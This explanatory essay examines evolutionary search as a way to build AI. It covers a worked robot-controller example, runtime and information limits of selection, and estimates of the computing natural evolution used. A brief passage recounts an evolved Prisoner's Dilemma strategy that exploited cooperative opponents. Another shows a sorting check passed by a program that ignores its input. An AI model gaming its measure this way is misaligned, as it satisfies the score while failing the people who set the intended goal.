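# Evolution as a method for producing AI systems with desired properties, and its limits in artificial life

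## Evolutionary search and the three questions asked of it

Evolutionary search is a computer problem-solving method loosely modeled on natural selection. A program makes a set of candidate solutions, tests them, discards the poor ones, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats. The candidates can be almost anything a computer can store, such as the shape of an antenna, a delivery schedule, an equation or the settings of a neural network. Researchers have proposed the method as a route to artificial intelligence since the first computers, and its merits have been in dispute for about as long. The usual argument for it, which the computer scientist Guszti Eiben gave in an interview with Emil Rijcken, is that evolution has already produced intelligence once, so artificial evolution should be able to produce artificial intelligence.

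Evolution requires variation (candidates differ from one another), inheritance (copies resemble their originals) and selection (some candidates leave more copies than others because of how they differ). Eiben and Smith (2015), in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that anything with all three must evolve, but these conditions alone don't determine what it will evolve towards.

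### One generation by hand

Suppose someone wants a small two-wheeled robot that can get around a furnished room. Its left and right front sensors each detect only whether something is in the way, so there are four situations: nothing ahead, an obstacle on the left, an obstacle on the right, or a wall that sets off both sensors. In each situation the controller runs each wheel forwards (1) or backwards (0), so 11 drives the robot ahead, 00 reverses it, 10 turns it right and 01 turns it left. Eight digits, two for each situation in the order above, describe a complete controller. Its score is the number of metres of floor the robot covers in a minute. Here are four random controllers, with invented scores.

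| Controller | Digits | What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 10 11 00 | Drives ahead; avoids obstacles on the left, hits those on the right; backs away from walls | 12 |
| B | 11 11 01 10 | Drives ahead; hits obstacles on the left, avoids those on the right; turns right at walls | 9 |
| C | 00 00 11 10 | Reverses blindly whenever the way ahead is clear | 2 |
| D | 10 01 10 11 | Spins on the spot whenever the way ahead is clear | 1 |

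Selection comes next. The simplest rule keeps the better half, A and B, and discards C and D. Many programs instead choose parents at random, giving each candidate a chance equal to its share of the total score. The total here is 24, so at each draw A has a 1/2 chance (12/24) and D has a 1/24 chance.

A and B now reproduce by crossover, in which the program cuts both strings after the fourth digit and swaps the ends. One child, E, gets the front of A and the back of B, giving 11 10 01 10. The other, F, gets the front of B and the back of A, giving 11 11 11 00. A random mutation then flips F's last digit, which changes it to 11 11 11 01. When tested, E avoids obstacles on both sides, turns at walls and scores 20. F hits every obstacle that sets off only one sensor and scores 7. The new population is A, B, E and F. The average score has risen from 6 to 12, and the best score from 12 to 20.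 Nobody had to work out how a robot should steer. Crossover was not essential either, since flipping the fourth digit of B would also have produced E.

The eight digits are the genotype, the inherited description of a candidate. The phenotype is the working system built from that description, here a robot that steers in a certain way. Selection does not act directly on the genotype. The review *Evolutionary robotics* (2015) describes a procedure in which the program translates the code into a robot or its controller, puts the robot in its environment and lets it act. Fitness is how much a candidate reproduces. In this example the score determines fitness, and engineers often call the score itself "fitness". The measure is the quantity that selection acts on, here the metres covered, and the evaluator is whatever assigns it, such as a program, a test or a person. The intended property differs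 from the measure. It is the ability to get around the room, presumably without damaging the furniture.

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. There are 2⁸, or 256, eight-digit controllers, and each has eight neighbours that differ from it by one digit. If fitness is height, good controllers are on hilltops, bad ones are in valleys, and selection pushes the population, a scatter of points, uphill. Inheritance matters because this climb depends on similar candidates having similar fitness, which Eiben and Smith make a condition of progress. The robot's encoding meets this condition because flipping one digit changes one wheel in one situation. Ordinary computer code mostly does not, so its landscape has hardly any slopes to climb. John Holland observed in the essay *Genetic Algorithms* (1992) that mutating the text of a FORTRAN program usually gives no working program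 at all.

### The families of method and their rival

The methods differ mainly in what they use as a genotype. Genetic algorithms, which Holland developed in the 1960s, use strings of symbols and rely heavily on crossover. Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs stored as branching trees, so a mutation can replace a whole branch and still leave something that runs. Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to lists of real numbers, score the noisy copies and move towards the better ones. Eiben and Smith treat all of these as versions of a single template.

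Neuroevolution means evolving neural networks, by any of these methods. Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025), in the textbook *Neuroevolution*, describe a simple version. The algorithm starts with 100 random sets of weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. It tests them all, keeps the best 20, fills the other 80 places with recombined and mutated offspring of those 20, and repeats. *The Genesys System* describes an early case in which simulated ants had to follow a crooked trail with gaps in it. The ants' controllers, some of them neural networks and some simple state machines, were random at first. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population followed the trail nearly perfectly.

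Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry, also includes evolution in which no designer's score decides what reproduces. In Thomas Ray's digital world, for instance, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves successfully spread. Eiben and Smith distinguish engineering from nature in the same way. In an evolutionary algorithm, someone fixes the fitness criterion in advance and it drives reproduction, whereas in nature an observer works out fitness afterwards, from which organisms survived and bred.

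The alternative to all of these is gradient-based training. A neural network is a large formula, and if its score changes smoothly with its weights, calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to each weight, meaning how much the score would rise for a tiny increase in that weight alone. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that raises the score, from *w* to *w* + η · ∂*J*/∂*w*, where *J* is the score and η is a small step size. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently, and Risi and colleagues credit it with most of deep learning's success. Testing a candidate network with a million weights gives evolutionary search one number, the score, while backpropagation gives a million slopes. But gradient-based training needs slopes, and the room robot's digits have none because a digit cannot flip by a small amount. Reinforcement learning,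 which trains a system on rewards for its own actions, partly avoids this problem by estimating a direction of improvement from trial behaviour, though it still mostly improves a single solution step by step.

### Turing's doubt and Holland's hope

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among the kinds of search that intelligence might involve. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he estimated that programming an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years. This seemed too slow to him, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to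 mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

Turing expected an intelligent experimenter to improve on evolution. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and the experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also would not have to wait for random mutations. Someone who could trace a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change that would fix it.

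The same essay recommends putting a random element into learning machines, so Turing was not objecting to chance itself. The problem is that a result alone conveys little information. Turing made this point about teaching only by reward and punishment, where the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Much the same is true of selection, which conveys nothing about a candidate except how well it did. Backpropagation later came close to doing by calculation what Turing had wanted from the experimenter, since it traces a poor result to particular places inside the machine. But Turing's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the experimenter could always do this. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, especially in the later stages of its education, and such a teacher will often be unable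 to say why the machine failed.

Others in the 1960s were more hopeful about blind variation. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) evolved finite-state machines, devices that switch among a fixed set of internal states as inputs arrive. They mutated a machine at random, ran parent and offspring on the data so far, and kept whichever scored higher. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later wrote in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that the method was first offered as an alternative way of generating artificial intelligence.

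Holland agreed that the earliest attempts had gone badly. He blamed their reliance on mutation and proposed mating as the remedy. In the room robot example, controller A contains the useful pattern 1110\*\*\*\*, where a star stands for any digit, and B contains \*\*\*\*0110. Crossover combined them in E. Holland called such patterns building blocks. Every eight-digit string fits 2⁸, or 256, patterns of this kind, so testing one string also gives a little information about each of those patterns. He argued that selection multiplies compact patterns roughly in proportion to their average fitness, even though nobody calculates those averages, and he called this effect implicit parallelism. If that is right, selection gets much more information from each trial than Turing's remark suggests.

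Holland's principles may not hold in general. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in *Adaptive Computation*, a sympathetic account of his work, call the question of how far they actually govern adaptive systems the most controversial part of his legacy. His 1975 book on the subject sold only 2,500 copies before its reissue in 1992, according to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*. When engineers did take up the method, many had heard a cruder message than the one he gave. According to *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (2000), Holland held that the mechanisms of evolution are general enough to shape artificial systems, but many people heard that copying them would work wonders.

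Holland's other argument, a practical one, was that evolution spares the programmer from "specifying in advance all the features of a problem". This does reduce the work, but the programmer must still specify how fitness is measured.

### Cost, reach and control

Turing's doubt and Holland's hope about evolution mostly concerned its speed. Judging evolution as a way to build AI requires answering two more questions, and people often mistakenly use an answer to one of the three to draw conclusions about another.

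The resources a search uses before it succeeds are roughly the number of candidates in a generation, times the number of generations, times the resources needed for one test. Eiben calls biological evolution "highly wasteful" and says that an artificial version with weeks or months to run cannot be as wasteful.

Reach is the range of properties the search can find. The encoding must be able to express a property, and selection must be able to lead the search to it. Eiben and Smith warn that an algorithm may be able to generate every solution and still search badly. Some fitness landscapes are deceptive, with uphill steps that lead away from the highest peak. Risi and colleagues, who advocate the method, argue that a population spread over several hills copes with deception better than a single climber.

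The question of control is whether the search produces the property its designers intended or only something that satisfies the measure. For example, Holland remarked that it is easy to check a sorting program by seeing whether each number in its output is larger than the one before. But a program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 also passes that check.

A search can succeed on all three questions. Eiben and Smith describe how engineers evolved a radio antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft by testing thousands of designs, many with shapes an expert would have been unlikely to draw. One of the antennas flew. It helped that measured performance is most of what anyone wants from an antenna. But a search can also succeed on any two of the questions and fail on the third.

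One question is how much computing evolutionary search needs. In the 1950s R. M. Friedberg let a computer alter its own instructions at random and steered the process by monitoring the results. It eventually produced a working program, on a task so simple that there is little difference between passing the test and doing the job. Yet *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand failures before the first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. A task made of two such parts would take several hundred thousand times longer, perhaps a million hours of computing, because the chances multiply. If each part succeeds once in 300,000 tries, both succeed together once in 90 billion. This estimate holds only if the machine gets no credit for solving one part.

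The room robot can fail on reach alone. Suppose its designers now want it to sweep an empty hall in strips, turning right at one wall and left at the next. They score it on exactly that, so a controller can earn full marks only by doing what they want. Testing all 256 controllers at a minute each takes a little over four hours, but none of them can alternate turns. A wall straight ahead always sets off both sensors, and a controller without memory always responds to the same reading in the same way. More searching would not help, but adding one digit of memory to the encoding might.

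Holland recounts an experiment by Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest that illustrates a failure of control. They evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who cooperate get three points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets five and leaves the other with nothing. A strategy was a string of 64 binary digits, one for each possible history of the last three rounds, which allows about 18 billion billion strategies. From a small random population, the algorithm quickly found tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Anyone who wanted a dependable cooperator would have been pleased that the search found one so quickly among so many strategies. But the algorithm selected for average payoff, and it went on to produce a strategy that got gullible opponents to keep cooperating while it defected, and played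 tit for tat only against those it could not bluff.

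## How many trials selection needs

Theorists usually measure how long an evolutionary search takes in evaluations, the number of candidates it tests before it finds one that reaches the target. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) defines running time this way, assuming that testing takes longer than everything else the program does. This is true of the room robot, because each test takes a minute of driving, while a computer can alter eight digits in almost no time.

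The amount of computing a search needs depends on how long each evaluation takes, which may be a microsecond for a formula or many hours for a neural network that has to be trained first. Elapsed time also depends on how many evaluations run at once. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that roughly 10,000 agents worked at the same time for about 88 hours, trying different approaches and building on the promising ones. A single agent would have needed about a century to put in the same hours, so running the agents in parallel shortened the wait but didn't reduce the total amount of work.

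### Three problems with a hundred bits

For very simple searches on artificial problems, theorists can calculate the number of evaluations almost exactly. The standard example, described in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024), is a search that keeps a single string of *n* bits. At each step, the search copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, so one bit flips on average. If the copy scores at least as well as the original, it replaces the original.

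Let *n* be 100. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and only one is the target. The search time depends on how the other strings are scored.

Suppose the score is the number of correct bits. The chance that a mutation repairs one particular wrong bit and leaves the other 99 alone is 1/100 × (99/100)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 270. With *s* wrong bits, the chance of progress is therefore at least *s* in 270, and the next improvement takes at most 270/*s* trials on average. A random string starts with about 50 wrong bits. Adding 270/50, 270/49 and so on through 270/1 gives about 1,200 trials, including 270 for the last bit alone. The true figure is a little lower because a mutation sometimes repairs two bits at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a formula, with main term *e* · *n* · ln *n*, that comes to about 1,069 for 100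 bits. Even this toy problem was hard to analyse. According to *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021), a precise estimate appeared in 1999 with a proof that others later doubted, and nobody securely established the factor *e* until 2010.

Now suppose the score counts only the correct bits before the first error. A string with 99 correct bits scores zero if the first bit is wrong. When the first *i* bits are right, a mutation raises the score only if it flips bit *i* + 1 and leaves the earlier ones alone, which takes 100 trials on average at the start and about 270 near the end. Bits beyond the first error don't affect the score, so they drift at random, and each has an even chance of already being right when the search reaches it. The expected total is therefore half the sum of the waiting times, or about 8,570 trials. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) quotes the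 general result for *n* bits, which is about 0.86*n*². Flipping an average of 1.59 bits per copy instead of one reduces this to 0.77*n*². Adjusting the rate as the search proceeds reduces it to about 0.68*n*², according to *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018). Ideal tuning therefore saves about a fifth of the trials, whereas scoring every correct bit would save seven-eighths.

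Finally, suppose the target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Theorists call this a needle in a haystack. The search gets no useful feedback until it finds the target, so no method can beat exhaustive search, as *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) points out. Trying the strings in any order without repeats takes about 6 × 10²⁹ trials on average, or 20 trillion years at a billion trials a second. The one-string search needs about three times as many, roughly 1.6 × 2¹⁰⁰, because it returns to strings it has already tried and more than a third of its copies contain no change.

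The target is equally rare in all three cases, so its rarity is almost no help in predicting how long evolution will take to find it. That time depends on whether partial success earns a better score. The same was true of Friedberg's two-part task.

A larger population does not reduce the number of evaluations on these problems if mutation is the only source of change. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that, at the usual mutation rate, every such method needs about *e* · *n* · ln *n* evaluations to reach a long target when the score counts correct positions, and that none needs fewer evaluations than the single string on the prefix problem. Testing many copies at once does save time. With 100 copies per generation, some copy extends the correct prefix in about every second generation, so the search finishes in roughly 110 generations instead of 8,570, but it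 uses about 11,000 tests. With 1,000 copies, it still takes about 50 generations and uses about 50,000 tests. Most of the extra copies are redundant because the search cannot begin the next step until it has found the current one.

### Better use of the same scores

Evolution is far from the best method even on the counting problem. Identifying one string among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities. A score between 0 and 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, so in principle about 15 scores might be enough. Lehre describes a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It tests a number of random strings proportional to *n*/log *n*, then works out which target would explain all the scores. The one-string search needs 1,069 trials because it uses each score only to decide whether to keep the copy, then discards it. This is close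 to Turing's complaint, and on this problem an experimenter who reasons about the results needs far fewer trials.

Lehre also gives a problem on which simple evolution fails but reasoning succeeds. The *n* points of a ring are in a hidden order, and the task is to select as many as possible without selecting two neighbours. The scoring misleads simple evolution, which needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with *n*. Lehre had the language model Claude Fable 5.1 design an algorithm in stages and prove a limit on its running time in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The model's algorithm selects two points at a time and uses the score to tell whether they are neighbours. It traces the ring this way, then selects every second point, taking a number of trials proportional to *n*² in total. When Lehre asked for an algorithm and proof in a single step, the same model offered only random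 search.

Such a method requires a person or model to identify how the scores relate to the structure of the problem. The usual argument for evolution is that it works even when nobody has identified that relationship. A well-known theorem describes the limits of searching without this knowledge.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to searches over a finite set of candidates with a finite set of possible scores. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well. On this average, evolution does no better than picking at random or deliberately moving towards worse scores.

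For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. If the first candidate scores 1, four assignments remain, and the second candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them. The same is true if the first scores 0. One result therefore never helps to predict the next, so no rule for using results can help.

Evolution can still be useful in practice, because nearly all the score assignments in the average have no pattern. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) makes this point by comparing the lengths of their descriptions. A typical assignment of a zero or one to every 100-bit string would take about 10³⁰ bits to write down, while a score that counts correct bits takes a few lines of code and the 100-bit target. Problems that people want to solve have scores they can describe or measure, and similar candidates often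 get similar scores, which is the condition that Eiben and Smith set for evolutionary progress. Some methods are better than others on such problems.

But a short description isn't enough. The needle in a haystack also takes little more than 100 bits to describe, yet if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, the average number of tests every method needs is half the number of candidates plus one half, or 128.5 for the room robot's 256 controllers. The theorems are a good objection to calling evolution efficient without saying on what kind of problem, but not to using it on a problem whose scores reward partial success.

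### How much information selection supplies

Keeping one candidate out of *k* supplies at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so one in two gives 1 bit, one in 16 gives 4 bits and one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. Because of the logarithm, harsh selection yields few bits per test. Supplying 100 bits takes at least 100 generations and 200 tests when the search keeps one of two candidates, and at least 10 generations and 10,240 tests when it keeps one of 1,024. These are upper limits on the information, and real searches fall well short of them. The one-string search makes 1,069 comparisons to settle 100 bits, less than a tenth of a bit each, because most copies are worse than the original and rejecting them supplies little information.

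In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the mathematics of natural populations to argue that evolution is a poor model for designers. If carriers of a new gene have 1 + *s* times as many children as others, the gene takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everyone in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Most such genes die out by chance first, because a new one has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading, or 6% here. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, the same mutation recurs only about once in a hundred generations. With a 6% chance of success each time, the population would wait some 1,700 generations for a copy that spreads.

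Yudkowsky adds that complex mechanisms take longer still because their parts depend on one another. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on both is unlikely to spread until B is common too. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can make one part in anticipation of another, change several at once and learn from a single failed test.

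Much of the delay in Yudkowsky's figures comes from weak selection, which an engineer can avoid. If a program always keeps the better half of 100,000 candidates and copies each survivor twice, the best variant takes over in about 17 generations, or in one if the program copies only the winner. An accurate test also prevents a good variant from dying out by bad luck. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that hundreds of rounds of testing might be worthwhile if each round takes few enough resources, and for software it often does. The argument about interdependent parts is harder to answer. In the prefix problem, which is an extreme version of it, each bit is worthless until all the earlier ones are right, and the problem takes eight times as many trials as the counting problem.

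A day later, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued for a limit that good luck could not remove. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is 3 bits. Mammals get closer to 1 bit per generation, and Yudkowsky held that this bit must be divided among all the genes in the population. A summary of the dispute, posted on the forum LessWrong, traces the limit to a paper by R. P. Worden. Yudkowsky also calculated that selection can protect at most 25 megabytes of useful human DNA against copying errors.

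Yudkowsky first tested the calculation with a small simulation of a sexually reproducing population, and the results did not match. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple the amount, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay asking readers not to cite the calculation, although he still thought that real species gain information at about the rate he had given.

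The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that populations can gain information from selection much faster if they reproduce sexually. In his model, a population that relies on mutation alone gains at most about 1 bit per generation, but one that recombines its genes can gain a number of bits proportional to √*G*, where *G* is the size of the genome. Suppose the genome has 10,000 bits, fitness is the number of correct ones, and each bit is correct in half the population. Most candidates then have between about 4,950 and 5,050 correct bits. Keeping the better half raises the average to about 5,040. Shuffling the survivors' bits among their offspring keeps that average and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add about as much again. Mutation can also restore the spread, but once most bits are correct, it turns more correct bits wrong than wrong bits correct.

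The gain can exceed one bit because culling half of a large population requires a separate decision about each candidate, and recombination lets one descendant benefit from many of those decisions. This partly supports Holland's belief in mating. But MacKay's model assumes that each bit adds the same amount to fitness whatever the others are. Worden rejected the result for that reason, since the genes of real organisms interact. The same assumption makes the counting problem easy, and we should not expect gains of this size where the parts depend on one another.

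Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that settles much of the dispute. Information here means how far selection has shifted the likely outcomes of evolution from what chance alone would produce. In an asexual population, the information gained in a generation cannot exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies. When half the candidates die and the rest leave two offspring each, that measure equals 1 bit, so a population of 1,000 could gain up to 1,000 bits. The limit doubles if selection acts on both parents of each offspring.

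The stricter limits come from assuming very strong selection. If a single candidate out of *N* immediately takes over the population, the population gains only log₂ *N* bits, as in the rule for keeping one in *k*. Weak selection on many genes at once is much more efficient. Hledík and colleagues also find that, when mutations are plentiful and selection on each gene is weak, the information that a given amount of selection can maintain scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which agrees with what Wei Dai saw in the simulation. So one bit per generation is not a general speed limit for a population, but a limit of 1,000 bits for 1,000 candidates is still only one bit per test. Hledík and colleagues also warn that breeders and programmers who select too harshly get quick gains but smaller ones later, because they use up the population's diversity.

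### Selection, inherited learning and search compared

All these calculations assume that inherited traits change only at random. But an AI system can learn while it operates, pass on what it has learned, and try out changes to itself before adopting one. Lo and Zhao at MIT built a mathematical model to compare how fast a population adapts under each arrangement.

In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and the environment is in one of two states. In one state, everyone who chose the first action has *m* offspring and everyone else has none; in the other, the reverse happens. A lineage inherits a behaviour *f*, the probability of choosing the first action. If that action succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage's average logarithmic growth per generation is log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*), which is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always chose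 the likelier action would die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao define a lineage's regret as the growth it loses by having the wrong *f*. Near the best behaviour, regret is proportional to the square of the error, so reducing the error to a tenth reduces the regret to a hundredth.

The environment then changes permanently. In the worked example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and all the others still have *f* = 0.4, which reduces their growth by about 8% in each generation. Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations of three ways of adapting.

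- **Darwinian evolution.** Nobody's behaviour changes. The well-adapted lineage grows faster and gradually replaces the other.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** The badly adapted lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit the improvement. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, here 10%.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the badly adapted lineage generates one or more variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, here anything up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best.

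The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce the population's regret to a given share of its starting value.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection alone is slow here mainly because the right behaviour is so rare at first. The adapted lineage is too small to matter for more than a hundred generations, and the rarer it is at the start, the longer this wait. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. Once the adapted lineage is common, regret falls from 10% of its initial level to 1% in only 20 more generations. Learning avoids the wait, because closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation leaves about a tenth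 of the gap after 22 generations, and so about a hundredth of the regret.

Lo and Zhao prove that the long-run rates of adaptation follow the same order if λ > 1 − *e*^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted lineage over the other. In the example, Δ is 0.081, so λ must exceed 0.078, and the chosen value of 0.10 is just above that. The condition is needed only to rank learning above selection, since adding search to learning always speeds it up. With a λ of 0.01, inherited learning takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, and selection alone is faster. A λ of 0.05 also fails the condition, but learning would still cut regret to 1% in about 45 generations, because it doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to grow.

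The assumptions heavily favour learning and search, because learning and every variant always move towards the new optimum. With one variant per generation, the fall from 22 generations to 6.2 comes from giving the lineage a second guaranteed improvement, worth a quarter of the gap on average, and not from selection, since the evaluator has no variants to choose between. Random mutations are not guaranteed to help, and on the 100-bit problems most of them are harmful or have no effect. The model shows how much faster adaptation can be when something already supplies the right direction, but it cannot show that an AI system will find that direction. Lo and Zhao prove that with a wrong target, the same process moves towards the wrong behaviour just as fast.

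Choosing among variants accounts for the smaller improvement, from 6.2 generations to 3.9, and requires more evaluations. Reaching 1% takes about six evaluations with one variant per generation and about 39 with ten. Lo and Zhao find that if the variants run in parallel and only time matters, adding more always helps, though with diminishing returns when each can close only part of the gap. If resources matter, or if the tests have to run one after another, there is a best number of variants. When testing a variant takes a twentieth of the time or resources of a generation of learning, that number is five in this example. It falls to two if learning alone closes 60% of the gap, and to zero if no variant can close more than half a percent.

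## What the cost of natural evolution says about evolving intelligence

Theorists can calculate running times only for problems with a simple structure, and evolving intelligence is not one of them. But natural evolution did produce human intelligence, so another way to judge the resources needed is to estimate how much evolution used and ask whether engineers could supply as much, or succeed with less.

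The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence, much as birds and insects showed that flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two ways of defending the second premise. One is that intelligence can't be a very hard problem if a blind process solved it, so engineers will solve it too, perhaps by quite different means. This relies on a confidence in engineers that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. The other is that engineers can run the evolutionary process themselves:

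1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as evolution carried out.
4. Evolutionary search will therefore produce human-level intelligence before long.

The first premise is well established. If a computer can do what a brain does, the premise also implies that some finite amount of evolutionary search is enough to produce intelligence. Whether anyone could run that much search depends on the other two premises.

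### Counting the operations

Shulman and Bostrom assume that the part of evolution relevant to AI began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, and that most of the computing would go into running the candidates' brains to test them, so they count neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and including all other animals raises this to 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) a second in a very simple model and up to 10¹⁰ in a detailed one.

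By their estimate, a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of this in one year, although their own figures multiply to 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. A century of progress at the usual rate, tenfold every 6.7 years, would have raised that to only about 10³¹.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total number of operations instead of the speed, assuming that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

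10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Counting every animal as a worm matters less than one might expect, because even seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 7 × 10²⁴ in total, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. For most of the period there were also no humans. Cotra called the result the evolution anchor and used it as one of six reference points for estimating how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra thought there was only about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more than that.

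Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ is a number of neurons, while Cotra's is a number of operations per second. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, Shulman and Bostrom's count implies a total of about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, roughly 3,000 times Cotra's total of 10⁴¹. Even Cotra's total is far beyond current hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists the largest known AI data centre as equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, it would need about 4.5 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

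### What the count omits and what a designer could skip

Both estimates cover only brains. Evolution didn't have to compute the bodies and surroundings that animals also need, but a simulation would. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects to the anchor for this reason. How much the omission matters depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating a world accurately down to its particles would be utterly infeasible. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but the process couldn't be sped up, so important stages might take millions of years. However, they doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A simple game or a set of mathematical problems needs little computing and may test reasoning more directly. Cotra mentions two further omissions: the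 evolution that came before true neurons, and the simulation of DNA, which for a tiny animal might take more computing than its nervous system.

A designer could also avoid much of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry cells use to obtain energy. Natural selection also did not consistently favor intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving, and lethal mutations kept recurring. Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many the search needed, and that luck strongly influenced which ones bred.

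Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they know of no good way to tell which. They doubt that savings would be enough to make the third premise hold. The hundred-bit problems show that rewarding partial success can save this much, but in those problems someone already knew how to measure partial success. For intelligence, a designer would need a series of tests in which each small improvement earned a better score and led towards the next.

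### Winfield's estimate in energy

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the roboticist Alan Winfield instead estimated how much energy evolution used, to counter the view that artificial evolution would soon lead to superintelligence. For comparison, people used about 539 exajoules (EJ, or 10¹⁸ joules) in 2010. As an upper bound for evolving humans, Winfield took all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, about 5.7 × 10¹² EJ. For a lower bound, he counted only our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to hominids, with guessed populations such as 1,000 hominids or 10,000 early mammals. He gives this bound as about 8,000 EJ, though the entries in his table multiply to only about 790. The bounds are so far apart because nobody knows how much other life human evolution required. People eat plants, for example, and many plants depend on insects.

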